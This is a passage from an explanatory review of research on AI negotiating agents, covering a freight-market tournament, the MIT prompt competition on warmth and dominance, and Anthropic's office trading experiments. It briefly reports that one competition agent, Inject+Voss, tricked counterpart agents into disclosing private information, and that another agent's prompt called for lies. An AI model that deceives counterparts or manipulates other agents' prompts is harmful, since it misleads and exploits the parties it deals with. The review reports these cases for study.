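MiCRO later entered the competition, coming ninth of 19 in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023, according to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025). The paper's version for three or more parties concedes only as often as its slowest opponent. If two agents each matched their fastest opponent instead, they would keep conceding to each other, and a stubborn third agent would benefit.

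### When the buyer can pick another seller

An ANAC agent that demands too much loses only if the talks end without an agreement, because its opponent has nobody else to negotiate with. In a market, an agent can reach an agreement and still lose the sale to a cheaper rival.

Suppose two sellers each have one camera, and both bargain with every buyer. The soft seller asks 150 and reaches agreement in 95% of its talks. The hard seller asks 170 and reaches agreement in 70%. A buyer who has agreed with both takes the cheaper camera if it is still available.

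| Buyers | Hard seller makes a sale | Hard seller earns | Soft seller makes a sale | Soft seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 2.5 | 95% | 47.5 |
| 2 | 70% | 49 | nearly 100% | 50 |
| 3 | 91% | 64 | nearly 100% | 50 |

The hard seller bargains the same way in all three rows, and in a duel it would earn 49, slightly more than the soft seller's 47.5. With a single buyer, it sells only when the soft seller's talks fail. With three buyers, the soft seller can serve only one, which leaves the hard seller two chances to find a buyer who will pay 170.

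### Nine agents in a freight market

De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, ran this kind of test on a larger scale. They all work for Freight Technologies, which develops software for freight brokering and negotiation. In their simulated market, shippers have goods to send and carriers have trucks. They designed nine agents, each with a shipper and a carrier version, and every shipper bargained with every carrier simultaneously over the price of one shipment.

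Each pair had 12 turns, six per side, and offers could only move towards the other side. An agent could see how its own other talks were going but not its rivals' talks. A carrier could ask for up to 7.5% above a route's reference price and accept as little as 7.5% below it.

After the talks, a matching procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962 decided which agreements went ahead. Each shipper applied to the carrier with which it had agreed the lowest price. Each carrier provisionally kept the applicant paying the most and rejected the rest, who applied to their next cheapest carrier, until no rejected shipper had a carrier left to try. A carrier scored the amount by which its price exceeded the reference price, or zero if it had no shipper.

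De Avila-Armenta and colleagues ran three versions of the market, one with nine agents on each side, one with carriers scarce (seven carriers, nine shippers) and one with shippers scarce (nine carriers, seven shippers). When one side was scarce, they rotated which two designs sat out. The table gives each carrier's match rate (the share of rounds in which it got a shipper) and its average margin over all rounds.

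| Carrier design | Balanced | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML2: imitates OPT2's offers, learned when to accept | 79%, $99 | 84%, $112 | 62%, $65 |
| RL: learned by trial and error in duels | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| OPT2: optimises against a forecast of the opponent's offers | 80%, $84 | 91%, $114 | 69%, $64 |
| OPT: simpler version of OPT2 | 79%, $80 | 87%, $79 | 76%, $75 |
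| IS: samples guesses of the opponent's limit | 69%, $71 | 82%, $115 | 23%, $31 |
| ML: imitates OPT2's offers only | 89%, $46 | 94%, $61 | 86%, $60 |
| RL2: learned by trial and error against rivals | 92%, $29 | 93%, $36 | 92%, $36 |
| RV: fixed rules, adjusted to its other talks | 92%, −$22 | 93%, $0 | 89%, −$40 |
| R: fixed rules | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

RL trained in one-to-one negotiations. It received a higher reward for a better closing price and zero if the talks failed, so it learned to maximise *V* = *a* × *s* from the break-even rule. It earned significantly more than all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but found a customer in only 16% of rounds when shippers were scarce.

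### Why RL lost its customers

Part of the drop was unavoidable, because with nine carriers and seven shippers, at least two carriers must go unmatched. The average match rate fell from 82% in the balanced market to 67%. But the rates for RL and IS each fell by 46 percentage points, and no other carrier's rate fell by more than 17.

Most of RL's drop probably came from its prices. The agents didn't learn during the tournament, and each pair bargained under the same rules in every market, so RL's talks were unlikely to fail more often than before. But the competition for shippers after the talks did change. Since the matching procedure sends each shipper to its cheapest carrier first, a carrier that loses an agreed deal almost always loses it to one with a lower price. The cheapest carriers, R and RV, barely lost any customers.

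De Avila-Armenta and colleagues blame the collapse on the design of RL and IS, neither of which allowed for a rival winning a shipper after a price had been agreed. That explains why RL didn't lower its prices, but it can't have caused the collapse by itself, because R, as they point out, didn't allow for this either, and its match rate hardly moved.

The published results don't separate impasses from agreed deals that went to a rival, so we can't tell how many of RL's talks ended in impasse. IS's loss of customers is also hard to explain by price alone. In the balanced market it earned about as much per completed deal as OPT2 ($103 and $104), yet it lost far more customers than OPT2 when shippers became scarce.

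RL's earnings held up better than its match rate. Its average margin fell from $90 to $41, which was still more than RL2 made with a match rate of 92%. RL's few remaining deals paid about 20% above the reference price on average, but a carrier could ask for no more than 7.5% above it, so RL must have got the rest by accepting very generous offers from shippers. At least one shipper agent made such offers because of a fault, so RL might have earned much less from better-built shipper agents.

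### Agents that gave too much away

The fault was in RL2, which De Avila-Armenta and colleagues had trained against rivals to avoid RL's problem. As a carrier, it kept a match rate of 92% or 93% in every market but sold cheaply, and as a shipper it overpaid. In one round they traced, it opened at about 94% of the most it was allowed to pay, and the carriers accepted at once. The researchers attribute this to its training, in which the input describing an agent's other talks never varied, so RL2 couldn't learn to hold out when those talks were going well.

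RL2's reward may also have contributed. It deducted 0.5 points for an impasse and 0.15 for losing an agreed deal to a rival, on a scale where the best possible price earned 1. In the earlier example with buyers' thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100, a penalty of 50 per impasse would cut the best demand from 50 to 25. A penalty this heavy would probably make an agent accommodating even if its training worked perfectly.

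Overpaying hurt RL2 as a shipper in the balanced market, but not clearly when carriers were scarce. In the balanced market, it made $788 per round, while the other eight shippers made between $1,039 and $1,125. When carriers were scarce, its high offers secured a truck in 81% of rounds, compared with 63% to 71% for the others, and its profit of $850 ranked fifth of nine. None of the differences in profit between shippers was statistically significant in that market.

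R and RV's losses came partly from the tournament's rules, so they are weaker evidence against soft bargaining than they seem. On its last turn, R would accept any price down to its permitted limit, which was 7.5% below the reference price. A carrier with no shipper scored zero, so under the tournament's scoring the true reservation value was the reference price. An equally soft agent with its limit set there would have rejected the loss-making deals.

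### Language models in the same market

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also tested nine language models in a smaller version of the market, where each competed with R, OPT2 and ML2 on its own side. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families and had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. All date from 2024 or early 2025, so they are much weaker than current models, and each ran on a single fixed prompt. Across both roles, the language models did significantly worse than OPT2 and ML2 in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none.

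The three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were far too accommodating as carriers. They found a shipper in 97% to 100% of rounds and lost between $88 and $136 per round on average. The strongest model, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted fewer matches as a carrier (82%) and made $25. As a shipper it averaged $1,264, the highest of all twelve participants, but 40 rounds were too few to show that it was better than the specialised agents.

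DeepSeek-R1 70B ran so slowly on the researchers' single graphics card that nearly every reply missed the 90-second limit, and it completed a deal in 2.5% of rounds. A carrier that never makes a deal scores zero, so DeepSeek-R1 still did significantly better in that role than R, which lost $61 per round in these markets.

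## The MIT competition: warm and dominant language-model agents

In the freight market, the researchers gave nine language models the same prompt. In an online competition in February 2025, Vaccaro and colleagues instead ran every agent on the same model and had a different person write each prompt, so differences in the agents' results come mainly from their prompts. The journal PNAS published the study in 2026. The July 2025 version, which gives the full statistics, reports 180,098 negotiations, far more than any other experiment on bargaining between language-model agents described here.

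The 278 entrants were professionals and students from around the world. About 31% described their negotiating experience as considerable or extensive, and nearly one in five had no background in computer science. In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. After the entrants had seen how their agents did, 197 people submitted prompts for the final round, which had three new scenarios: the sale of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In each scenario, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice, once in each role, for a total of 392 negotiations per agent.

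The chair sale resembles the camera sale. The seller can return the chair to a store for $40 and the buyer can get a similar one there for $120, so the surplus is $80. An agent scores the difference between the price and its outside option, or zero if the talks fail. The two contracts are integrative, with several issues that matter more to one side than to the other. Each side can earn up to 3,500 points from a contract and gets 500 without a deal.

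All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that was cheap and followed prompts closely in pilot tests. Vaccaro and colleagues told each agent to forget any prior knowledge of negotiation and take its whole strategy from the entrant's advice. They also reminded it that it could walk away.

### Scoring the prompts

Vaccaro and colleagues had a larger model, GPT-4.5, read each prompt and rate how much it emphasised warmth and dominance, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive or forceful and pressing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and these ratings agreed well with the model's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance on a correlation-type measure).

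These scores describe the text of a prompt, not how hard a line the agent took in its offers. GPT-4.5 was told to count advice about both aggressive opening offers and a forceful manner as dominance, so the dominance score mixes two of the things people call "tough".

An agent's warmth and dominance scores can be a poor guide to its offers. The whole prompt for an agent called Loser was "Be the worst negotiator possible", which scored 0 for both warmth and dominance. Yet Loser took a very hard line as a seller in a published transcript. It politely asked $200 for the chair and never changed its price, even though the buyer had said that the store charged $120.

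To estimate the effect of each trait, Vaccaro and colleagues fitted the equation

*outcome* = *constant* + *b*₁ × *warmth* + *b*₂ × *dominance*,

where *b*₁ is the change in the outcome that goes with one extra point of warmth when dominance stays the same, and *b*₂ is the same for dominance. For the agreement rate they used a version of the equation that predicts the odds of a deal. They ran the analysis once on all negotiations and once on closed deals only.

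### Warm agents closed more deals on worse terms

The table shows what their estimates imply for an agent whose prompt scores 50 points higher on one of the traits. Figures in parentheses are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Scenario | Average, all negotiations | 50 points warmer: all negotiations | 50 points warmer: closed deals | 50 points more dominant: all negotiations | 50 points more dominant: closed deals |
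|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | $37 | +$6 | −$6 | (−$1) | (+$0.50) |
| Used chair | $28 | +$3 | (−$1) | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment contract | 1,634 points | +112 | −33 | (+26) | +28 |
| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +226 | −90 | (−17) | (+10) |

Warm agents earned more overall in all four scenarios because they closed more deals. On average, agents reached agreement in only 75% of the table sales, 68% of the chair sales, 69% of the employment contracts and 63% of the rental contracts. A prompt 50 points warmer was associated with an agreement rate about 11 percentage points higher in the final round and about 19 points higher in the table sale. In the deals they closed, warm agents earned less, except in the chair sale, where the difference was negligible.

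Dominance had a smaller and less consistent effect. Dominant agents claimed more per closed deal in the chair sale and the employment contract. In the chair sale they also earned more overall, because they closed about as many deals as other agents. But dominance made no measurable difference in the table sale, which was also a negotiation over price alone, so the chair sale is the competition's only clear case in which dominance helped agents earn more overall.

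Dominant agents did not reach significantly fewer deals in any of the four scenarios. The only sign that dominance reduced deals came from an additional analysis of the table sale, in which a deal was less likely when the counterpart was more dominant. Impasses were associated mostly with a lack of warmth.

All these effects are modest. Judging from the published figures, warmth and dominance together explain about a tenth of the differences between agents' average earnings in the two price negotiations, and about a quarter in the contracts. The rest came from other things in the prompts.

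In this competition, taking a hard line barely hurt agents' ability to find good trades across issues. Closed employment contracts were worth about 4,300 points to the two sides together, and most came within 100 points of that. A prompt 50 points more dominant reduced the combined value by about 7 points, and greater warmth didn't change it. Warm agents created more value only because they closed more contracts.

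Much of that extra value went to the other side. In the rental contract, an agent earned about 228 more points if its own prompt was 50 points warmer, and 325 more if its counterpart's was. The counterpart's warmth also raised an agent's score more than its own warmth did in the other three scenarios. This makes sense, since both sides gain from a deal that would otherwise have failed, but the warm agent accepts somewhat worse terms. A principal who makes its agent warmer therefore benefits, but slightly less than the firms it bargains with.

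The entrants moved in the opposite direction. Among the 157 people who took part in both rounds, prompts became less warm and more dominant after the feedback from the first round. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may explain the change. They attribute the final round's lower agreement rates to its more complex scenarios, but complexity can't explain why the chair sale had a lower rate than the table sale, since both were simple price negotiations. The more hard-line prompts may have contributed.

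### Four agents

An agent called The Art of the Deal scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its prompt, modelled on Donald Trump's book, called for extreme demands, personal attacks, ultimatums and lies. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, and it lost so many deals that it struggled to claim value.

In its published transcript, The Art of the Deal, acting as the seller, asked $150 for the chair, mocked the buyer's offers and came down to $140. It refused an offer of $125, which was $5 more than the store charged and $85 more than the seller could get elsewhere. The buyer went back to $120, and the seller told it to pay $140 or stop wasting the seller's time. The buyer left to buy from the store.

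The price alone was reason enough for the buyer to leave, even without the insults. A buyer who could get a similar chair for $120 should not pay $140, however charming the seller. Loser was civil but insisted on $200, and lost its sale in the same way. Both transcripts are consistent with the experiment by Mertes and colleagues, in which people walked away mainly because the offers were poor value.

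Therapist 2.0 combined a warm manner with a hard line. Its prompt scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. The prompt told the agent to build rapport above all, to ask about the other side's life and motives, and to use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value". It also told the agent to open with an extreme offer. MIT Sloan reports that the agent did well at closing deals, claiming value, creating value and leaving its counterparts satisfied.

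As the seller of the chair, Therapist 2.0 opened at $150 and came down in shrinking steps to $135, $130, $128 and $126, adding a compliment or a friendly question almost every time. The buyer, which had said in its first message that the store charged $120, agreed to pay $126 for the chair and a small cushion.

The Art of the Deal and Therapist 2.0 opened at the same price, and both faced a buyer willing to pay $125. One kept conceding a little and the other stopped at $140. The two transcripts show that an agent can be warm without being accommodating, though they can't show whether tone or concessions mattered more in general. In the wider results, Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found little sign that warmth and dominance interfere with each other, so a prompt that scores high on both should have roughly the sum of the two effects.

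NegoMate won the competition. Its prompt made the model write out a long analysis before negotiating, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The analysis covered the agent's goals, the importance of each issue, the other side's likely priorities, the range of acceptable prices and a plan for conceding. The prompt also told the agent to keep the analysis from its counterpart and to let the other side name a price first. NegoMate ranked first for points earned in the contracts, second for its counterparts' satisfaction and third for value created.

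In one chair sale, NegoMate planned to go no lower than $100, although its outside option was only $40. It sold the chair for $100, claiming $60 of the $80 surplus. Its success suggests that preparation can matter more than whether an agent is hard or soft, though it doesn't settle which of those does better. The advantage of preparing may not last, because many newer models reason before they answer without being told to.

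Inject+Voss came second for value claimed. It tricked counterparts into disclosing private information and used advice from the negotiation writer Chris Voss, answering unwelcome offers with "How am I supposed to do that?" In its published transcript, a buyer opened at $100 and paid $120, which gave Inject+Voss the entire surplus.

Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which badly hurt its overall standing, but it still earned more for its principal in price negotiations than nearly every other agent. Most buyers in the published transcripts revealed what they could pay without being tricked. In all six chair sales, the buyer mentioned the store's price of $120 in its first message, revealing the most it should rationally pay.

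### Does ruthlessness fail?

MIT Sloan sums up the competition in the headline "Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator". In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, also written for the school, Walsh adds that many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. The headline fits The Art of the Deal but not Inject+Voss. Whether ruthlessness failed depends a good deal on how the competition scored the agents.

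The organisers ranked agents on four criteria: the value they claimed, the value both sides created together, the counterpart's satisfaction and the number of messages they needed. They measured satisfaction with a questionnaire designed for people, which a language model filled in on the counterpart's behalf. These answers carry some information. When Vaccaro and colleagues had a model read transcripts of negotiations involving people and guess how each person had rated the experience, its guesses correlated with the real ratings at 0.58.

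But the satisfaction scores depended mostly on whether there was a deal. In the chair sale they averaged about 5.7 after an agreement, almost regardless of price, and the published averages imply about 3.4 after an impasse. Value created also depended almost entirely on whether the contract closed. An agent that saved a deal by accepting poor terms therefore gained on three of the four criteria. That scoring is reasonable if the agent's principal cares about the relationship. For a principal who cares only about money, value claimed across all negotiations is a better measure, and in the chair sale dominance increased it as much as warmth did.

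The competition didn't assign prompts at random, so the regressions can't show that warmth caused the extra deals. People who write warm prompts may also write better ones. Agents that scored 50 points higher on warmth also asked about one more question in every five messages, and the questions may have helped more than the kindness. A prompt can also score low on warmth without being hostile. Loser's five-word prompt scored zero because it didn't mention warmth. A cleaner test would compare versions of the same prompts with and without friendly language.

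The choice of model matters too. GPT-4o-mini made mistakes that a careful negotiator would not. Two of the six published buyers offered $125 for a chair they could get for $120. In another transcript, an agent called Mr. Nice Guy, as the seller, asked $100, and the buyer suggested a price closer to the store's $120. Mr. Nice Guy then lowered its price to $90 and eventually sold for $80. Such errors were common in the table sale. The surplus there was about $100, and the amounts agents claimed in closed deals had a standard deviation of $63. If every price had been inside the bargaining zone, the standard deviation could not have exceeded $50, so some agents must have agreed to deals that were worse for them than no deal.

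GPT-4o-mini also failed to reach a deal in a quarter to a third of its negotiations, although a deal would have benefited both sides in every scenario. This gave warm agents many chances to close deals that would otherwise have failed. The leading models in Zhang and colleagues' price negotiations closed nearly all the possible deals, so warmth would help models like those much less.

The table sale shows how much this could change the result. The regression estimates imply that an agent 25 points colder than average claims about $53 per closed deal, and one 25 points warmer claims about $47. The first row below uses the average agreement rate in the competition. The second assumes an average of 95% and the same effect of warmth on the odds of a deal.

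| Average agreement rate | Colder agent | Warmer agent |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | closes 65%, earns $34 | closes 83%, earns $39 |
| 95% | closes 92%, earns $49 | closes 97%, earns $46 |

The colder agent fails the break-even rule in the first row and passes it in the second. Nobody has checked whether warmth would have the same effect on the odds of a deal with a stronger model. But warm agents' advantage in this competition depended on how often talks failed, so it could disappear as models get better at closing deals.

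Each negotiation in the competition was also a one-off, so agents were not later punished for insulting or tricking a counterpart, or rewarded for being kind. Vaccaro and colleagues expect warmth to matter more, or at least differently, when agents can remember each other. MIT Sloan quotes Vaccaro comparing the result with the success of "nice" strategies in Axelrod's tournaments, but the players in those tournaments met repeatedly and could retaliate.

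Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, the MIT negotiation researcher who ran the competition with Vaccaro, on another limit: "Warmth may matter less when the power imbalance is extreme." A side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other treats it. In the chair sale, both sides had a store to fall back on. A small supplier negotiating with Walmart's agent may have no other customer of that size, so it might put up with treatment that would have sent the competition's buyers to the store.

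### How this compares with people

Some research on people seems to contradict the competition's results. In a field experiment described by her university, HKUST in Hong Kong, the negotiation researcher Martha Jeong and her colleagues posed as buyers and wrote to people selling iPhones on Craigslist, a classified-ads site. Tough, firm messages led to larger discounts than warm, friendly ones. In a laboratory study where pairs haggled over an antique sugar bowl, warm buyers paid 15% more on average.

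Jeong and colleagues controlled for the offers people made, so their result is about tone specifically. They suggest that a polite buyer can come across as weak, and outside raters did see the tough buyers as more dominant. Toughness also seemed to have no social downside, since sellers enjoyed negotiating with tough buyers as much as with polite ones.

The conflict with the MIT results is smaller than it looks. Discounts and prices are terms of a deal, so they should be compared with the competition's closed deals, where warm agents also tended to do worse. In the table sale, 50 extra points of warmth lowered the roughly $50 an agent could expect from a closed deal by $6. In the competition, warmth also helped agents close many deals that might otherwise have failed, a benefit that can't be detected in an experiment that compares prices.

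The people in Jeong's studies and the entrants at MIT also had opposite expectations, and both groups overlooked part of the trade-off. HKUST reports that the negotiators felt they had to be warm and friendly and didn't notice that this hurt their results, whereas many of the MIT entrants assumed that ruthlessness would work on a machine.

Research on opening offers comes closer to measuring a hard line, because it varies what people ask for. Petrowsky and colleagues found that ambitious openings led to better terms and more impasses, and left the people who received them less satisfied, by 0.40 standard deviations. Two further experiments with 2,121 people traced these effects to different causes. A high opening improved the terms by drawing attention to whatever would justify a high price, which raised the counteroffer. It caused impasses and dissatisfaction by making recipients angry.

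The competition doesn't necessarily contradict this. Its dominant agents closed about as many deals as the rest, but a dominance score is a poor measure of the size of an opening offer, so the competition can't show that extreme openings are safe between language models. It is also unclear whether anything like anger affects these negotiations. The buyer who left The Art of the Deal was courteous to the end and gave its budget and the store's price as its reasons. An ambitious opening would work better on an agent that walks away only when the price is too high than on a person who is offended by it, provided the seller lowers the price in time.

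Petrowsky and colleagues also found that both the benefits and the costs of an ambitious opening shrink as a negotiation covers more issues. The competition showed a similar but weaker pattern. Dominance raised overall earnings in one of the two price negotiations and in neither of the contract negotiations. When a negotiation covers several issues, pushing hard on all of them is less precise than choosing which ones to concede.

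In the 34 studies of human negotiators that Hüffmeier and colleagues pooled, hard-liners did best when they could see the other party, when the other party was a man, when they had instructions to maximise their own results, and when they knew the bargaining zone. Software agents usually have such instructions, and a buyer that announces the store's price reveals a good part of the bargaining zone. Soft negotiators did best when they accurately matched the other side's concessions, which MiCRO tries to do and Mr. Nice Guy failed to do.

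Hüffmeier and colleagues expected soft bargaining to do better when impasses were likely and costly, as the break-even rule would suggest, but it didn't. The way researchers study negotiation may partly explain this. Mertes and colleagues point out that many experiments penalise participants for failing to agree or strongly imply that they should reach a deal, so impasses are probably rarer in the laboratory than in real life. When impasses are rare, hard-liners get better terms and lose few deals. In the MIT competition, where the instructions reminded every agent that it could walk away, about three in ten negotiations failed, and cold agents did worse as a result.

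## Anthropic's office markets: whether telling an agent to be aggressive helps

The entrants at MIT wrote their prompts to win a competition, but most people who use a bargaining agent will probably give it only a sentence or two on how to behave, such as "negotiate hard" or "be nice". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run two experiments with its own staff on what such instructions achieve. *Project Deal* (2026) describes the first, a week-long market for personal belongings in Anthropic's San Francisco office in December 2025.

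Sixty-nine employees took part, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agent's prompt. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, the office messaging platform, in ordinary language and with no set procedure for making offers. The employees could not step in once trading began.

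Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real, and participants learned which one after completing a survey. In that run, more than 500 items were listed and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then exchanged the goods in person, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

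### What aggressive instructions did

One employee told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. Another wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler" because the trades were with coworkers. Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and judge whether each person had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared those who had with those who hadn't.

Aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item, a gap that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.43). A gap at least this large would turn up 43% of the time if the instruction made no difference. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more. But these sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and once Anthropic accounted for that, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more than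 other buyers for comparable purchases, a difference that was also well within chance.

Adjusting for asking prices can hide some of the gain from a hard line, because a high opening demand is part of a hard line. Anthropic measured how much of the range between a seller's asking price and minimum price the agent kept. Suppose two people each sell a lamp and would accept $10. One asks $20 and gets $15, and the other asks $30 and gets $20. Both agents keep half the range, so they score the same, although the second seller earns $5 more by opening higher.

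Some of the $6 was a real reward for a hard line if aggressive employees asked more for similar things, but not if they owned better things. Better goods seem the likelier explanation. The average item sold for about $20, so asking $26 more for similar things would probably have put off many buyers, and there is no sign that aggressive sellers sold less. Either way, the adjusted result is about the effect of the instruction to be aggressive at a given asking price, so it doesn't show that asking prices are unimportant.

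### A small effect or too little data

Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than aggressive instructions. The table compares their effects. The ranges are rough 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published estimates and *p*-values, and they show which true effects are reasonably compatible with the data.

| Change | Outcome | Estimate | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|
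| Aggressive seller | Chance of selling an item | +5.2 points | −8 to +18 points |
| Aggressive seller | Price, allowing for asking price | +$0.95 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
| Aggressive buyer | Price paid | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |
| Opus seller instead of Haiku | Chance of selling an item | +6.6 points | 0 to +13 points |
| Opus seller instead of Haiku | Price | +$2.68 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Opus buyer instead of Haiku | Price paid | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

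For buyers, the data are consistent with an aggressive instruction saving $3, which would be more than the estimated saving from a better model, or costing $4. The estimates for instructions are less precise partly because Anthropic could compare the same person with Opus and with Haiku, whereas each person had given only one set of instructions. An employee who asked for aggression in the interview had an aggressive agent in all four runs, so running the market four times produced more trades without adding new people to compare.

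That also means the comparison is between different kinds of people. Those who ask for a hard bargainer may own different things, value them differently or care more about money than those who want to seem nice. Random assignment rules out such differences when comparing models, but people chose their own instructions.

It is also unclear how differently the aggressive agents bargained. Anthropic argues that Claude followed instructions well, citing Rowan, who asked for an agent that spoke like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck" and got one. This shows that Claude would adopt a tone, but an agent could sound aggressive in every message and still concede as quickly as the others.

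The setting probably weakened the effect too. Half the items sold for $12 or less, the traders were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive. Unlike in the MIT chair sales, a seller who lost one buyer could wait for another, so a failed negotiation didn't have to mean a lost sale. These conditions are very different from those facing a purchasing department that tells its agent to be aggressive with a supplier.

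### What the stronger model did

In Project Deal, using a stronger model seems to have led to both more deals and better terms, whereas a hard line tends to win better terms but fewer deals. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents (*p* = 0.001), in a market where the average agent took part in five or six. They also sold for more and bought for less. Anthropic warns that the price effects may be somewhat overestimated, because Opus agents may have found better opportunities as well as bargained better.

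Two examples suggest how the model made a difference. An Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several buyers bid it up to $65. In another run, a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Part of Opus's advantage on the ruby came from opening higher, which it did without being asked. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and for $38 when Haiku was.

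The $65 sale of the bike to Rowan involved little hard bargaining. Rowan's cowboy agent announced in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend. Even so, the seller's agent asked for about $75 and said it was open to discussion. Rowan's agent offered $55, the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference, and they settled at once. A hard-line seller's agent could have tried to get much closer to $100.

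These gains come largely at the other side's expense. If a seller upgrades from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by about $2.68, and if the buyer then upgrades too, it falls by about $2.45, almost back to where it started. The extra deals, however, can benefit both sides, because those sales would not otherwise have happened.

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Of the 28 survey respondents who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the bundle of purchases and sales from their Opus run and 11 preferred the one from their Haiku run. Average fairness ratings were almost identical, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was even-handed.

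This is weaker evidence than it seems. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. The fairness scale also ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so deals that were lopsided in opposite directions could average out to 4. Still, it is plausible that people missed a loss of two or three dollars, since someone who sells a bike for $38 doesn't normally get to see a parallel market in which it sold for $65.

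A purchase at a good price could still be worthless to the principal. One employee's agent correctly worked out his taste from a short interview but didn't know what he already owned, and it bought him a snowboard identical to the one he had.

### Trading books under assigned instructions

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent onto an open trading floor to pitch, haggle and make deals with the other agents. Each person also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic score how well the agent had served them.

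This time the employees didn't choose how hard their agents pushed. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, reports that 201 employees took part. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and half to see that everyone else also got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its result six times as much, or by about 0.12.

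If that scale ran evenly from a person's tenth choice to their first, 0.02 would be about a fifth of a place in the ranking, and 0.12 about one place. A difference of 0.02 would then mean that about one ruthless agent in five gets a book one place higher than a cooperative agent would have.

Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The repetition makes it less likely that the result was due to chance, and assigning the instructions removes the main weakness of Project Deal. Together, the two experiments suggest that a general instruction to bargain hard helps slightly, at least among Claude agents in a friendly market.

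Some of the ruthless agents' small lead probably came from the generosity of the cooperative half. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, says that some cooperative agents knowingly took books their owners had ranked lower so that every agent would get one. Like the hard agents that demanded 70, a ruthless agent benefits from having soft ones around. A firm therefore can't tell from this lead what it would gain by sending a ruthless agent into a market where all the others are ruthless too.

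Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about the people they represented. After the five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of two books agreed with its owner's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This limits what any bargaining strategy can achieve. Suppose an agent competes for one of two books. If it always gets the book it ranks higher, its owner gets the book they prefer 61% of the time. If it gets that book only half the time, its owner gets the preferred book 50% of the time. Winning every time instead of half the time therefore raises the owner's chance of getting the preferred book by 11 percentage points. If the agent knew its owner's taste perfectly, the increase would be 50 points.

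An aggressive agent that knows little about its owner's preferences may fight hard for a book the owner doesn't want. Interviewing the owner for longer might improve the results more than writing a tougher prompt. A purchasing agent with an exact price limit has less of this problem, so aggressive bargaining could help more when only price is being negotiated.

### Studies in which prompts mattered

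Other researchers have found larger effects of prompting. In *NegotiationArena* (2024), Federico Bianchi and colleagues had language models play simple bargaining games, including a sale between one buyer and one seller. Agents told to act desperate or aggressive won more often than agents without a persona. Acting desperate raised an agent's payoff by about 20% against an ordinary GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's demographics and how they prompted their agents affected how well the agents did. Anthropic describes this as somewhat in tension with its own result, though it says Project Deal does not settle the question of prompting.

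Part of the conflict comes from using "prompting" to mean different things. Anthropic tested one feature of a prompt, whether the agent's owner had asked it to be aggressive. A whole prompt also contains price limits, priorities and a plan, any of which can matter more than a request about attitude, as NegoMate's win at MIT suggests. In Project Deal, every agent already had its owner's asking and minimum prices, so telling it to be aggressive could change less. An instruction about when to concede, such as "be patient", is more specific and could have a larger effect.

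The number of possible partners may explain some of the rest. In *NegotiationArena*'s sale, the buyer and seller had only each other, so an agent that gave in to pressure had no better offer to turn to. In the office market, a buyer facing an aggressive seller could look at other listings, and a seller who received a lowball offer could wait. A hard line therefore risked losing business to rivals, as in the freight market.

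The strength of the other side may also matter. Desperation and aggression both worked on GPT-4, even though they are nearly opposites. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 yielded to almost any emotional pressure. Newer models may resist better. Rowan's down-on-his-luck cowboy was in effect a desperate persona, and it got $10 off the bike from an Opus seller, while the Haiku seller sold it to the same buyer for $38. But this is a single bike, and Haiku generally sold for less, so the pleading may have had nothing to do with the lower price.

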